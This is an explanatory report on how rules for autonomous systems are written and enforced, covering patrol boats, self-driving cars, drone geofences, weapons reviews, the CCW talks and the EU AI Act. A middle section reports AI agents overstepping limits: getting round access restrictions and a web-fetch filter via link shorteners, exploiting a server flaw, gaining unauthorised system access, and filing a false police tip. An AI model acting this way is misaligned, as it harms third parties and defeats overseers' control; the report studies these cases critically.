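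If the navy writes "10 seconds" in the bracket, the boat passes as it is. But suppose simulator trials show that the slowest trained operators need 30 seconds to look at the picture, check the chart and decide. If the navy writes "30 seconds" instead, the boat fails and the engineers have to change it. They could fit sensors that recognise a vessel at 1,050 metres. They could program the boat to stop when it sees an unidentified vessel, which halves the closing speed and gives the operator exactly 30 seconds at the existing range. They could also make the boat wait for approval, so that a slow operator would miss an interception instead of letting the boat ram a fishing vessel. The engineers would also need to allow for any delay in the data link, since two seconds in each direction would leave the operator four seconds less.

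The number in the bracket therefore involves a trade-off, and the supplier and the operators may well want different numbers. The right number also depends on conditions that the requirement has to state. Thirty seconds may be ample for an operator with one boat but too little for an operator with six, two of which raise an alert together. Boardman and McNeish warn that people can lose control over a group of systems even when they control each one separately.

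Designers can reduce the pressure on the operator in those 30 seconds by having some decisions made earlier. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), by van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, recommends making moral decisions in advance as far as possible and keeping live control for late corrections. The navy could decide before the patrol that the boat must never block a vessel inside a fishing ground. The operator would then have fewer cases to judge.

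Most of the sample requirements cover only what the machine makes possible. The group added one on suitable training environments, but no requirement on the boat can ensure that the navy puts a rested and competent operator at the screen. NATO's research organisation published a report on the subject on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. According to the summary in Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, human control is part of a complex system of people and technology and should not be treated as a simple attribute.

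### The conditions a car is built for

Carmakers write down limits like the boat's as an *operational design domain*, the conditions (such as roads, weather, speed and area) in which an automated system is designed to work. For the family car that drives itself on motorways, the domain might be dual carriageways with a central barrier, speeds up to 70 miles an hour, and no snow or heavy rain. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 34503 in 2023 to give makers and authorities a common way to describe these domains. The standard sorts the conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and moving elements such as traffic.

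The car must also be able to detect the limits of its domain. Engineers might define the limit for heavy rain by how far ahead the camera can still make out lane markings. If they also require ten seconds' warning before the owner takes over, a car travelling at 70 miles an hour must detect the end of its domain about 313 metres ahead. It can easily do this for a motorway exit by using a map. A cloudburst comes without such warning, so the car must slow down at once, hand over at the first sign of bad weather, or be good enough to keep driving in the rain.

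A domain restricts the car only if the software enforces it. In 2016 a Tesla with its Autopilot driver assistance switched on hit a lorry crossing a highway in Florida, and the car's driver died. The manual had described the conditions Autopilot was designed for, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had been able to use it on a type of road outside them. In 2017 the board recommended that makers build in safeguards to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

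The best-known vocabulary for automated driving comes from SAE International, an engineers' association, in a document called J3016. SAE wrote the 2021 edition jointly with ISO. It has six levels:

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns or helps momentarily, as in emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
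| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout |
| 3 | Drives within its domain | Must take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives within its domain and brings itself to safety if something goes wrong | Need not take over |
| 5 | Drives wherever a human driver reasonably could | Need not take over |

The family car, which lets its owner read until it signals for a handover, is at level 3. A driverless taxi that serves one city is at level 4, because it has no driver to fall back on but can operate only within that city.

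These levels record the maker's design intent. Under J3016, the maker assigns a level and nobody measures it. Two cars could behave identically and have different levels because one maker expects the driver to watch the road and the other doesn't. A test team can't work out a car's level by counting how often it needs help. Level 4 means that the maker intends the car to cope without help, but J3016 sets no standard for how well it must cope. The levels are still useful because they specify who must watch the road, which the driver who died and the designers of Autopilot needed to agree on.

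### Standards that ask for an argument

Other standards deal with how safe the machine is. One is UL 4600, which covers the evaluation of autonomous products and reached its third edition in 2023. Its publisher, UL Standards & Engagement, is an American non-profit that develops safety standards through committees that include makers, researchers and officials. Under UL 4600, the maker must write a safety case, choose measures that would show after launch if an assumption was wrong, and have someone independent assess all of this. The standard also has long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and prompts the maker to consider each one. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate or require a particular road test. The maker of the family car might claim that owners take over within ten seconds, support this with trials, and then count late takeovers on real roads. If many owners are slower, the maker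 has to revise the safety case and probably the car.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though no part has broken. In the Florida crash, for example, Autopilot had not been designed to deal reliably with a lorry crossing its path. Under the standard, engineers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They then redesign the system or restrict its use to address the known hazards, and search for unknown ones through analysis and testing. This search can find hazards that a fixed list of tests would miss. Engineers must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as an owner falling asleep. The maker decides what level of remaining risk is acceptable and must justify that level.

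Robots that work close to people have their own standard, ISO 13482, which dates from 2014. ISO's robotics committee wrote it for personal care robots, including machines that fetch things, support a person's body or carry a passenger. The committee has been working on a wider edition for service robots. The 2014 standard covers hazards such as collisions, instability and wrong decisions by the robot. Under it, as under other machinery standards, designers should remove a hazard if they can, then guard against it, and only then warn the user. If a lifting robot could crush a hand, for example, its designers should first consider a weaker motor or a wider gap, and rely on a warning sticker only as a last resort.

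All three standards leave the maker a good deal of discretion. A strict numerical rule would be easier to check, but a committee can't foresee every robot and street, and a maker could pass a fixed test while neglecting whatever it doesn't cover. But this discretion also means two honest assessors may disagree about whether a safety case is convincing.

A taxi company can make UL 4600 binding by writing it into its contract with a carmaker, and can then refuse delivery if the assessor finds a gap. Legislators can refer to a standard in a law, as California's vehicle rules do with the SAE levels. Otherwise the maker may follow as much of a standard as it likes, but it can't honestly claim to comply if it has ignored the requirements.

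### A fence in the software of every drone

About a decade ago, the Chinese company DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, began restricting where its customers could fly, although US law didn't require it to. Its drones found their position by satellite and checked it against a database of zones that the company updated. In the strictest zones, such as those around major airports, the motors would not start, and a drone approaching from outside stopped at the boundary. In other zones, a pilot with a verified account could unlock the drone. Pilots with official permission to fly in a strict zone had to send DJI their documents and wait.

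On 13 January 2025 DJI announced that it was removing the hard limits on where its drones could fly in the United States. It replaced its own zones with data from the Federal Aviation Administration and turned the former no-fly zones into "enhanced warning zones", where the pilot can dismiss a warning and fly on. The company argued that the pilot is ultimately responsible under aviation rules, and that US drones now broadcast an identification signal that helps the authorities find offenders. It had begun similar changes in Europe a year earlier.

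The airframes, motors and pilots stayed the same, but one company's decision changed what every updated drone did when its pilot flew towards a runway, on a scale that no training course or police patrol could match. But the geofence also stopped fire crews and inspectors who had good reason to fly, and the company couldn't know about all of them.

The evidence on safety is thin. DJI stated that the change had produced no sign of increased risk in Europe. Brendan Schulman, the company's former head of policy, wrote that substantial evidence over the years had shown that automatic geofencing contributed to aviation safety, and he expected its removal to matter most for pilots who know little about airspace. Both had an interest in the success of a policy they had defended. A DJI drone damaged a firefighting aircraft near Los Angeles on 9 January 2025, four days before the announcement, so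 the change can't have caused the accident. The old system was still in place and did not keep every drone away from danger.

Incident counts wouldn't easily settle the question, because airline pilots who report a drone usually can't identify its make, and drone pilots update their apps at different times. DJI probably has the best data, since it could compare how many people tried to enter a blocked zone before the change with how many dismissed the warning afterwards. Until somebody publishes such a comparison, it is reasonable to think the fence stopped many careless pilots but few determined ones, who could modify the software or buy another brand.

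### Written rules for software agents

A geofence leaves the machine nothing to interpret. Van Diggelen and colleagues place machines on a spectrum according to how much they must interpret. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that people made when they launched it. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises a ship's sound works from a vaguer description, and a vessel that neutralises whatever it classifies as a threat must interpret even more. The researchers see no clear boundary between carrying out a decision and making one.

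Specifications for software agents built on language models leave a lot to interpretation. Developers write documents describing how the models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They use these specifications to produce and grade training examples, and the training makes the described behaviour more likely. No part of the program checks each action against the text and blocks those that conflict with it.

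*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models follow their developers' specifications. Its software split the specifications into separate statements, wrote prompts aimed at each one, and had a model from the same developer judge the answers. A developer passed only if its specification, model and judge were consistent with one another. Across 16 models from six developers and more than 100 statements, the gaps in consistency reached 20 per cent.

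The test was lenient because each company's own model graded the responses. But the prompts deliberately targeted the rules, so the figure doesn't measure how often models break them in everyday use, and some of the failures may be grading errors. The models also only answered prompts rather than acting on real websites, where a lapse can affect people who have never used the product.

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is a document of this kind for the models Microsoft develops itself. The draft was published on 14 September 2026 (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*) and runs to 37 pages (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models in an interview reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To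 Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, an article in the education technology magazine THE Journal (2026), reported that the draft code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revision to guide development from 2027. The code had therefore not changed any model's behaviour when the article was published, much like the NATO group's sample requirements before their brackets are filled in.

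Engineers could fill some of those brackets. For the rule about failing a task, they could give a model 1,000 tasks that it can complete only by getting round a restriction, and count how often it stops and reports the problem. The company would have to decide what counts as a restriction and how many failures are too many for release.

Anthropic's experience suggests that this rule is hard to satisfy. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) groups Claude's actions into four categories. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. It also used link shorteners to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal,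 state and local agencies. The company judged the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less severe than earlier incidents.

Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent one of the forms to a local police department, saying that it might have information about a homicide and recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area". It left the name and contact fields empty. The model had seen nobody. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to be honest, so the company had specified the right behaviour in general terms, but the model still made a false claim when it filled in the form.

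The link-shortening cases are different because the maker had built a limit into a tool, but even a limit in code has to describe the right thing. A short link is an alias for another address, so a filter that examines only the address it receives can miss where the link leads. A drone's geofence fails in a similar way if the drone has the wrong position.

### How often models overstep

Published rates vary widely, partly because people count different things. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. That is 21 per cent, but with so few runs the underlying rate could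 plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 per cent. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its generally released models were off, so the figure is a warning about this set-up and not an estimate of the rate for ordinary customers.

At the other extreme, *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports from the company's own monitoring that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions. A completion is one response from the model, and an agent may generate hundreds in a single job. If the rate were exactly one in 10,000 and a job took 200 completions, the chance of at least one circumvention would be 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2 per cent, assuming that each completion carries the same independent risk. A company that ran 2,000 such jobs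 a day would expect circumventions in about 40 of them.

The same summary includes tests of destructive behaviour in a coding tool, where the testers supplied the beginning of the model's response. Mythos Preview behaved destructively in 18 to 25 per cent of these tests, compared with 40 to 48 per cent for the older Claude Opus 4.6. Newer training had roughly halved destructive behaviour in these tests but had not eliminated it. Anthropic advised early users of Mythos Preview not to deploy it unmonitored, so the company did not treat trained behaviour as a sufficient safeguard.

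Large searches of past records give a third kind of number. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three but missed the set containing the fourth. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other case as severe. Four in 481 million isn't a failure rate, because the model may never have had the chance to reach a real system in most of those transcripts. The review also relied on one Claude model to recognise misconduct by others.

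In all four cases, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the real internet. No behaviour document would have corrected that false information. A good document might make a model more likely to stop if it noticed that the websites were real, but a correctly configured network would have prevented the intrusions whatever the model concluded.

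Anthropic responded to the October findings at this level by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

### Binding rules and wishes

A specification settles what a machine does when something other than the machine's own judgement enforces it. The patrol boat gives its operator 30 seconds because the navy will refuse a boat that doesn't. A drone with DJI's old software stayed out of the zones in its database because the software overrode the pilot. Both rules were precise, and somebody had the power and the motive to insist on them. DJI's restriction bound only the pilots, because it lasted only as long as the company wanted it.

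An unfilled bracket, a domain that appears only in the manual and an SAE level without evidence of performance are statements of hope or intent. Behaviour documents for AI models have more effect once developers train models on them, because the training makes a model overstep less often. But they can't guarantee what a model will do in a particular case, so a buyer should read them as they would a reliability figure.

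This suggests that somebody who lets an agent book travel should set the limits that must never fail outside the model, for example by giving the agent a payment card with a ceiling of 500 euros and no access to the company's other accounts. The document can cover matters that nobody can reduce to a number, such as how to treat a hotel clerk or when to ask about an odd request. But hard limits also block useful actions, as DJI's customers found. An agent without web access can't submit a false police report, but it also can't book a flight. Once the owner restores access, much again depends on how the model interprets its instructions.

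## What regulation can reach and what it misses

A company can stop an agent from emptying its accounts by denying the agent access. Public authorities can similarly enforce a requirement, for example by refusing an approval, fining a maker or ordering cars off the road. What they can achieve depends on when they may act and against whom, and weapons law and civilian product law differ in both respects.

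| | Weapons | Civilian products |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | The state that wants the weapon reviews whether it is lawful | An outside authority approves the product, or the maker certifies it |
| During use | The law of war binds commanders and crews | Traffic law and operating conditions bind owners and operators |
| After use | The state investigates its own forces, and courts may try individuals | Regulators can order a recall, suspend an approval or fine the maker, and victims can sue |

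The same state often orders an autonomous weapon, judges whether it is legal, uses it and investigates the results, whereas a carmaker usually has to satisfy a separate regulator that doesn't sell cars.

### The legal review of a new weapon

The main legal check before a weapon enters service comes from Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty with 174 member states. A member that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a member, but the Pentagon has conducted its own legal reviews since 1974. These reviews are still required when the need for senior officials' approval is waived.

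The treaty leaves the procedure to each state. Reviewers usually begin by deciding whether the item is a weapon, or a means or method of warfare. This is easy with a rifle but harder with a network of sensors and software. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari warns that the definition governments adopted in September 2026 could cover equipment merely because it can feed data into an autonomous attack. Reviewers might then have to examine a sensor not built for use with a weapon. Sari found it unclear whether governments intended this.

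The reviewers then collect a technical description, the planned uses and the test results. The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews sets out three questions for them to answer in order:

1. Does a treaty or customary rule that binds the state prohibit or restrict this particular weapon?
2. If not, do the general rules on weapons prohibit it? These rules rule out weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, weapons that nobody can aim at a specific military target, and weapons whose effects nobody can limit. They also protect the natural environment from widespread, long-term and severe damage.
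3. If no rule settles the matter, would the weapon violate the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience?

No treaty bans autonomous weapons as a class, so one rarely fails the first question unless it carries something illegal, such as poison gas. The second question is the most important for autonomy. A lawyer reviewing an ordinary rifle can leave it to the soldier to tell fighters from civilians, but when the machine picks the target, the lawyer has to ask how well it does so, in which surroundings, and what its commander will know. The third question comes from the Martens clause, which dates from the Hague peace conference of 1899. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause alone can make a weapon unlawful or only helps them interpret other rules.

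A review can end in approval, approval with conditions, a demand for changes or rejection. Suppose a drone is designed to attack military radar vans. It makes no mistakes in trials over open country, but near towns it sometimes attacks airport radars. The lawyers could approve it for open country only, forbid its use within a certain distance of an airport, or send it back for engineers to add a second check. If the drone could not distinguish the two kinds of radar anywhere, they would have to reject it. The law does not set an acceptable error rate. The lawyers need only consider the drone's normal or expected use, not every way somebody might misuse it.

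Legal reviews often come too late to influence a weapon's design. SIPRI presented a study of military procurement at an event in March 2026. A note on the event by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes procurement as the phase in which armed forces specify how people and the machine will interact and conduct legal reviews. Lawyers who join at the start can ask for an abort function before engineers have settled the weapon's layout. If they first see a finished product, their state can buy it, refuse it or restrict its use, but refusal is harder once the state has paid for development or promised the weapon to its troops.

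Article 36 also places its duty on states, not companies. A manufacturer can develop and advertise an autonomous weapon for years without a legal review. The buyer can use the contract to demand test data and access to the software, but the manufacturer may want to keep these secret. In September 2026, Türkiye, which has not joined the Protocol, put on record that nothing in the GGE's report should require anyone to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript of the meeting. A reviewer may need this material to find out what a weapon learned to recognise.

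Compliance is difficult to judge from outside. Researchers have identified formal review procedures in only about 20 states, and governments rarely publish their decisions, so people outside the armed forces usually can't find out whether a particular weapon passed or what conditions the lawyers attached. The review can still prevent a bad weapon from reaching troops, particularly where the lawyers have the authority to stop a purchase.

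### What governments agreed in September 2026

On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the GGE adopted a set of "elements" for a future instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The elements are not a treaty, but they show which parts of the touch-point map governments can agree to include.

Under the definition, a lethal autonomous weapon is a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and attack a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by its human operator. But a system falls outside the definition when the people who plan or carry out the attack choose the specific target and the timing, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

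Shortly before the adoption, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained where the exclusion ends. It can still apply when people choose a group of targets, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they choose only a class of targets and let the system find members of it, the system remains an autonomous weapon. He added that the test is what a system can do, rather than what its designers built it for. The group had considered and rejected wording based on purpose.

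By this test, the anti-tank shell from the 2018 talks appears to count as an autonomous weapon, because its sensors select the vehicle. A salvo fired at a line of tanks that the crew has identified would not count. This boundary resembles the US directive's boundary for semi-autonomous weapons.

The drafts contain material on all six touch points. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft dated 18 December 2025, set out the measures in detail, and governments changed several of them before September:

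| UN touch point | Draft of December 2025 | Developments by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Political direction | States refrain from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that can't comply with the law of war | The chair deleted the paragraph |
| Research and development | Designers take the rules into account; states reduce bias in data | Governments kept measures against bias in data and AI models |
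| Testing, evaluation and certification | Legal reviews, also after significant modifications; realistic simulations | Reviews remain, but Türkiye insisted that each state follow only its existing obligations |
| Deployment, training, command and control | Trained crews in a responsible chain of command; limits on targets, duration, area and number of attacks | Governments kept the chain of command and limits on targets, duration and area |
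| Use and abort | No significant change to the mission without a human; timely deactivation or self-destruction | Governments kept deactivation, to the extent possible |
| Post-use assessment | States investigate and report incidents that may have broken the law | Governments confirmed that responsibility can't pass to a machine |

The deletion in the first row removed one of the few passages that would have restrained states before a weapon existed. The chair explained the deletion in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the meeting on 3 September. He said some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening states' existing duties. He left the matter for possible later negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Armenia wanted the text to address transfers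 of these weapons and the danger of them ending up in the wrong hands.

The ICRC noted that the July 2026 draft had also required a weapon's workings to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Some delegations objected that these terms had no agreed meaning in the law of war, and the chair added explanations, hoping to keep the paragraph. These qualities matter at several touch points, because testers need to predict a weapon's behaviour and investigators need to trace it.

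The elements are weakest on outright bans. According to the ICRC in 日本時事新聞, governments failed to agree on the content of new prohibitions or restrictions and mostly confirmed general principles of existing law. A ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict had wide support but did not reach the final text. The elements also do not ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC fears such weapons would spread from armies to police forces, where human rights law permits force only as a last resort.

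Governments also disagree about whether the agreed parts add anything. Türkiye's delegate stated that the references to human judgement and control set no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control at every phase of use. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, had wanted reviews, testing and training to become legal obligations. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, it asked the group to delete the phrase "in addition to their legal obligations" from the passage on these measures.

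### The Review Conference and the missing treaty mandate

The elements went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. In 2025, 42 states had called an earlier draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and by September 2026 more than 70 backed the group's work as such a basis, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the September text an incomplete record of the group's progress but a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

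The conference endorsed the elements but did not authorise negotiations on a treaty. It instructed the GGE to draw up an instrument in 2027 and 2028 "without prejudging its nature". The group must also recommend whether governments should adopt the result as a binding protocol. It will meet for ten days a year, beginning on 1 March 2027, and report to the CCW's members in 2028.

In a working paper dated 4 November, the United States had argued for a non-binding document. It reasoned that governments could revise such a document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It wanted a five-year mandate, with a first version by the end of 2029.

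Russia also holds that existing law is enough. At a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate said he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions or prohibitions. He accepted that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. Jurist, a legal news service, reported that Russia raised procedural objections at the conference itself. At the preparatory meeting, China supported continuing to develop rules and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone.

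Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. They proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft that year. They wanted governments to settle the remaining disputes during negotiations rather than discuss them again first. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number of supporters at 98, though Jurist describes these as states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

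The ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the result a significant step forward. The result is some progress, because the GGE must now write a whole document rather than just list what one might contain. But the GGE will meet for only 20 days over two years, fewer than the seven states wanted for a single year. It also still works by consensus, so a government that prevented treaty negotiations in 2026 can also prevent a recommendation for a binding protocol in 2028.

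The UN General Assembly can act by majority. On 29 October its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution urging CCW members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Supporters could try to negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and they would probably stay out of this one too.

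Even a CCW protocol would bind only the states that join it. As of May 2026, 111 of the 128 CCW members had joined the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons. Governments agreed to ban those lasers before anybody had used them in war. Autonomous weapons are harder to give up because armies already rely on some of them, such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles.

### Approval before sale and certification by the maker

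Governments use two main systems to regulate cars before sale. Under *type approval*, which Britain, Japan and the EU use, the maker presents a type of car to a public authority, which has it tested and then approves or refuses it. Under *self-certification*, which the United States has used since a 1966 law, the maker declares that its cars meet the federal safety standards and starts selling them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys some cars to test, investigates complaints, and can order a recall when it finds a safety defect, but it does not approve cars in advance.

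This difference explains why the UN's new rules on automated driving come in two versions. Under the binding version, participating countries recognise one another's approvals. The other version is a template for an agreement that also includes countries with self-certification, such as the United States. A country that votes for the template must consider adopting it into its own law but doesn't have to do so.

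Self-certification works best when the standard sets something measurable, such as a car's stopping distance. NHTSA has no comparable standard for how well software drives. A driverless taxi with a steering wheel and ordinary brakes can therefore meet every federal standard even if no federal official has judged how it handles a junction. States such as California fill part of the gap with permits.

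Many existing standards also assume a human driver. A carmaker that wants to leave out the steering wheel may need an exemption, which can cover at most 2,500 vehicles a year. In September 2025 NHTSA announced plans to revise its rules on gear selection, windscreen wiping and defrosting, and lighting for vehicles without manual controls. These changes would remove obstacles to selling such vehicles, but would not require a test of how well they drive.

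American regulators rely more on evidence from the road. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. These reports can reveal problems that no test track would show, but only after other road users have encountered them. An approval authority can stop a fault before anyone is hurt if its tests cover the right situation. But officials may lack the staff or knowledge to check complex software, and even formal approval can come close to self-certification. Before the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, the US aviation regulator had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work.

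Britain's Automated Vehicles Act combines approval before use with supervision afterwards. Officials first check the vehicle against technical rules, then decide whether it can drive itself safely and legally in the places where it will operate. They depend on the company for much of the evidence, so the Act makes it a crime for the company to give false safety information or withhold what officials need. The penalty is heavier if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result. In weapons reviews, a state has to rely on its contracts and ordinary criminal law to get honest information.

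In June 2025 the British government said it would allow small pilot services, such as taxis without a safety driver, from spring 2026, ahead of the main scheme. Pilots let officials gather evidence before they open the roads to every maker, and a failure in a pilot affects far fewer people than one in a mass-produced car.

### The European duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act of 2024 directly regulates human oversight of high-risk AI systems, with duties for both the providers and the organisations that use them. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

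The provider must also help the overseer remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This part of the duty is the hardest to enforce. If a recruiter uses software that ranks job applicants, an inspector can check that the screen explains the ranking and has a button to reject it. But a recruiter with 400 applications to process in a day may accept every ranking without reading further, like the soldier who presses "fire" whenever the computer prompts them. The inspector would have to look at the workload and the number of rejected rankings as well as the software.

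The duty was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. Lawmakers had left much of the detail to standards committees, and the committees were late in producing the technical standards, so in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duty. Under their agreement it applies from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

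The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it sets no oversight requirements for autonomous weapons. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft either. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under transport law. The oversight requirements for a car that drives itself on motorways therefore come from vehicle regulations.

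Neither the CCW elements nor Article 14 of the AI Act would clearly oblige the maker of an armed police robot to provide an override. The CCW deals with armed conflict, so it would not govern ordinary policing. The AI Act's list of high-risk police uses includes tasks such as judging the reliability of evidence, but not the use of force. Human rights law and national police law would still restrict what officers may do with the robot.

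### Tesla's recall of two million cars

Tesla's Autopilot shows what a regulator can change after millions of machines have been sold. The system steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road. In August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation because Teslas using Autopilot or its cruise control had repeatedly hit parked emergency vehicles. The agency concluded that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed but recalled about two million cars in December 2023, nearly all those it had sold in the United States.

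Tesla updated the cars' software remotely. The update made the visual warnings more prominent and the steering function simpler to switch on and off, and it added checks on the driver's attention, particularly away from motorways. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention could temporarily lose access to the function. The update did not confine the system to the roads Tesla had designed it for, despite the recommendation to do so after the Florida crash.

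NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 reported crashes up to August 2023. It sorted 467 of them into three patterns. In 211, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. In 145, the car left a slippery road, and in 111, it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the steering function. The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse appeared to play a part.

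When the agency closed that case, it opened another to determine whether the recall had worked. It had learned of 20 crashes involving cars with the new software. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Testers at Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, found that they could still use Autopilot with the cabin camera covered. This is good evidence of a weakness in the attention checks, though it doesn't show how many owners exploit it.

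The 20 crashes don't show whether the update made driving safer, because some crashes would have happened even with a very good remedy and the count doesn't account for how far people drove with Autopilot on. The software reached the cars much faster than NHTSA could assess its effect. The agency's second inquiry was still open in late 2025, well over a year after it began, and NHTSA had not published a finding on whether the remedy was adequate.

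Tesla could have produced better evidence with a staged release, sending the update to a random half of the cars first and comparing the two groups on crashes per mile and the time drivers spent looking away from the road. The other half would have kept the weaker safeguards for a few more weeks, which is a real objection when a regulator suspects a dangerous defect. NHTSA could reduce that risk by giving every car the basic fix at once and testing only stricter versions against each other, such as a longer suspension or a block on using Autopilot away from motorways.

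## Does marketing change how a system is used?

Names, advertisements and demonstrations may all affect how closely people supervise a machine. Tesla's recall changed the cars' software but not the name "Autopilot". When NHTSA closed its first investigation, it warned that the name could lead drivers to overestimate what the system can do. A sales claim can also determine which laws the maker has to obey, whether or not any customer believes it. Sellers can also forbid certain uses in the contract, as an AI company tried to do with the US military in 2026.

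### A claim can bring in new legal duties

Many product laws depend on a product's *intended purpose*, the use its maker declares. EU law takes advertisements into account as well as the manual, which largely prevents a maker from declaring a modest purpose in the manual while promising much more in its advertisements. Under the AI Act, the intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies "in the instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements", and in the technical documentation. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation has a similar definition, which covers the label, the instructions, "promotional or sales materials or statements" and the maker's clinical evaluation.

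Suppose a company sells a robot that chats with older people at home and reminds them to drink, and advertises it as a companion. Software for lifestyle and well-being isn't a medical device under the regulation, so the robot only has to meet the ordinary rules for consumer products. Then the marketing department adds a sentence to the website saying the robot can detect the first signs of dementia in its owner's speech.

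The robot has not changed, but the company now claims that it helps diagnose a disease. Software that provides information for diagnostic decisions generally belongs in class IIa or higher, on a scale from I to III. The company would need clinical evidence for its claim, and an independent assessor would have to check the product before sale. Because the robot uses AI and needs this outside assessment, it would also count as high-risk under the AI Act, which requires human oversight of such products from August 2028. The company can either meet these requirements or remove the claim.

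A maker can also reduce its duties by claiming fewer uses for its product. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice considered BioSemi's ActiveTwo, a machine that records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. A competitor argued that BioSemi could not sell it without medical certification. BioSemi replied that it didn't intend the machine for medical use. The court held that such a machine is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The rule is sensible, since otherwise a heart-rate monitor for runners might need the same approval as hospital equipment. But it gives makers a reason to disclaim uses that they know some customers have in mind.

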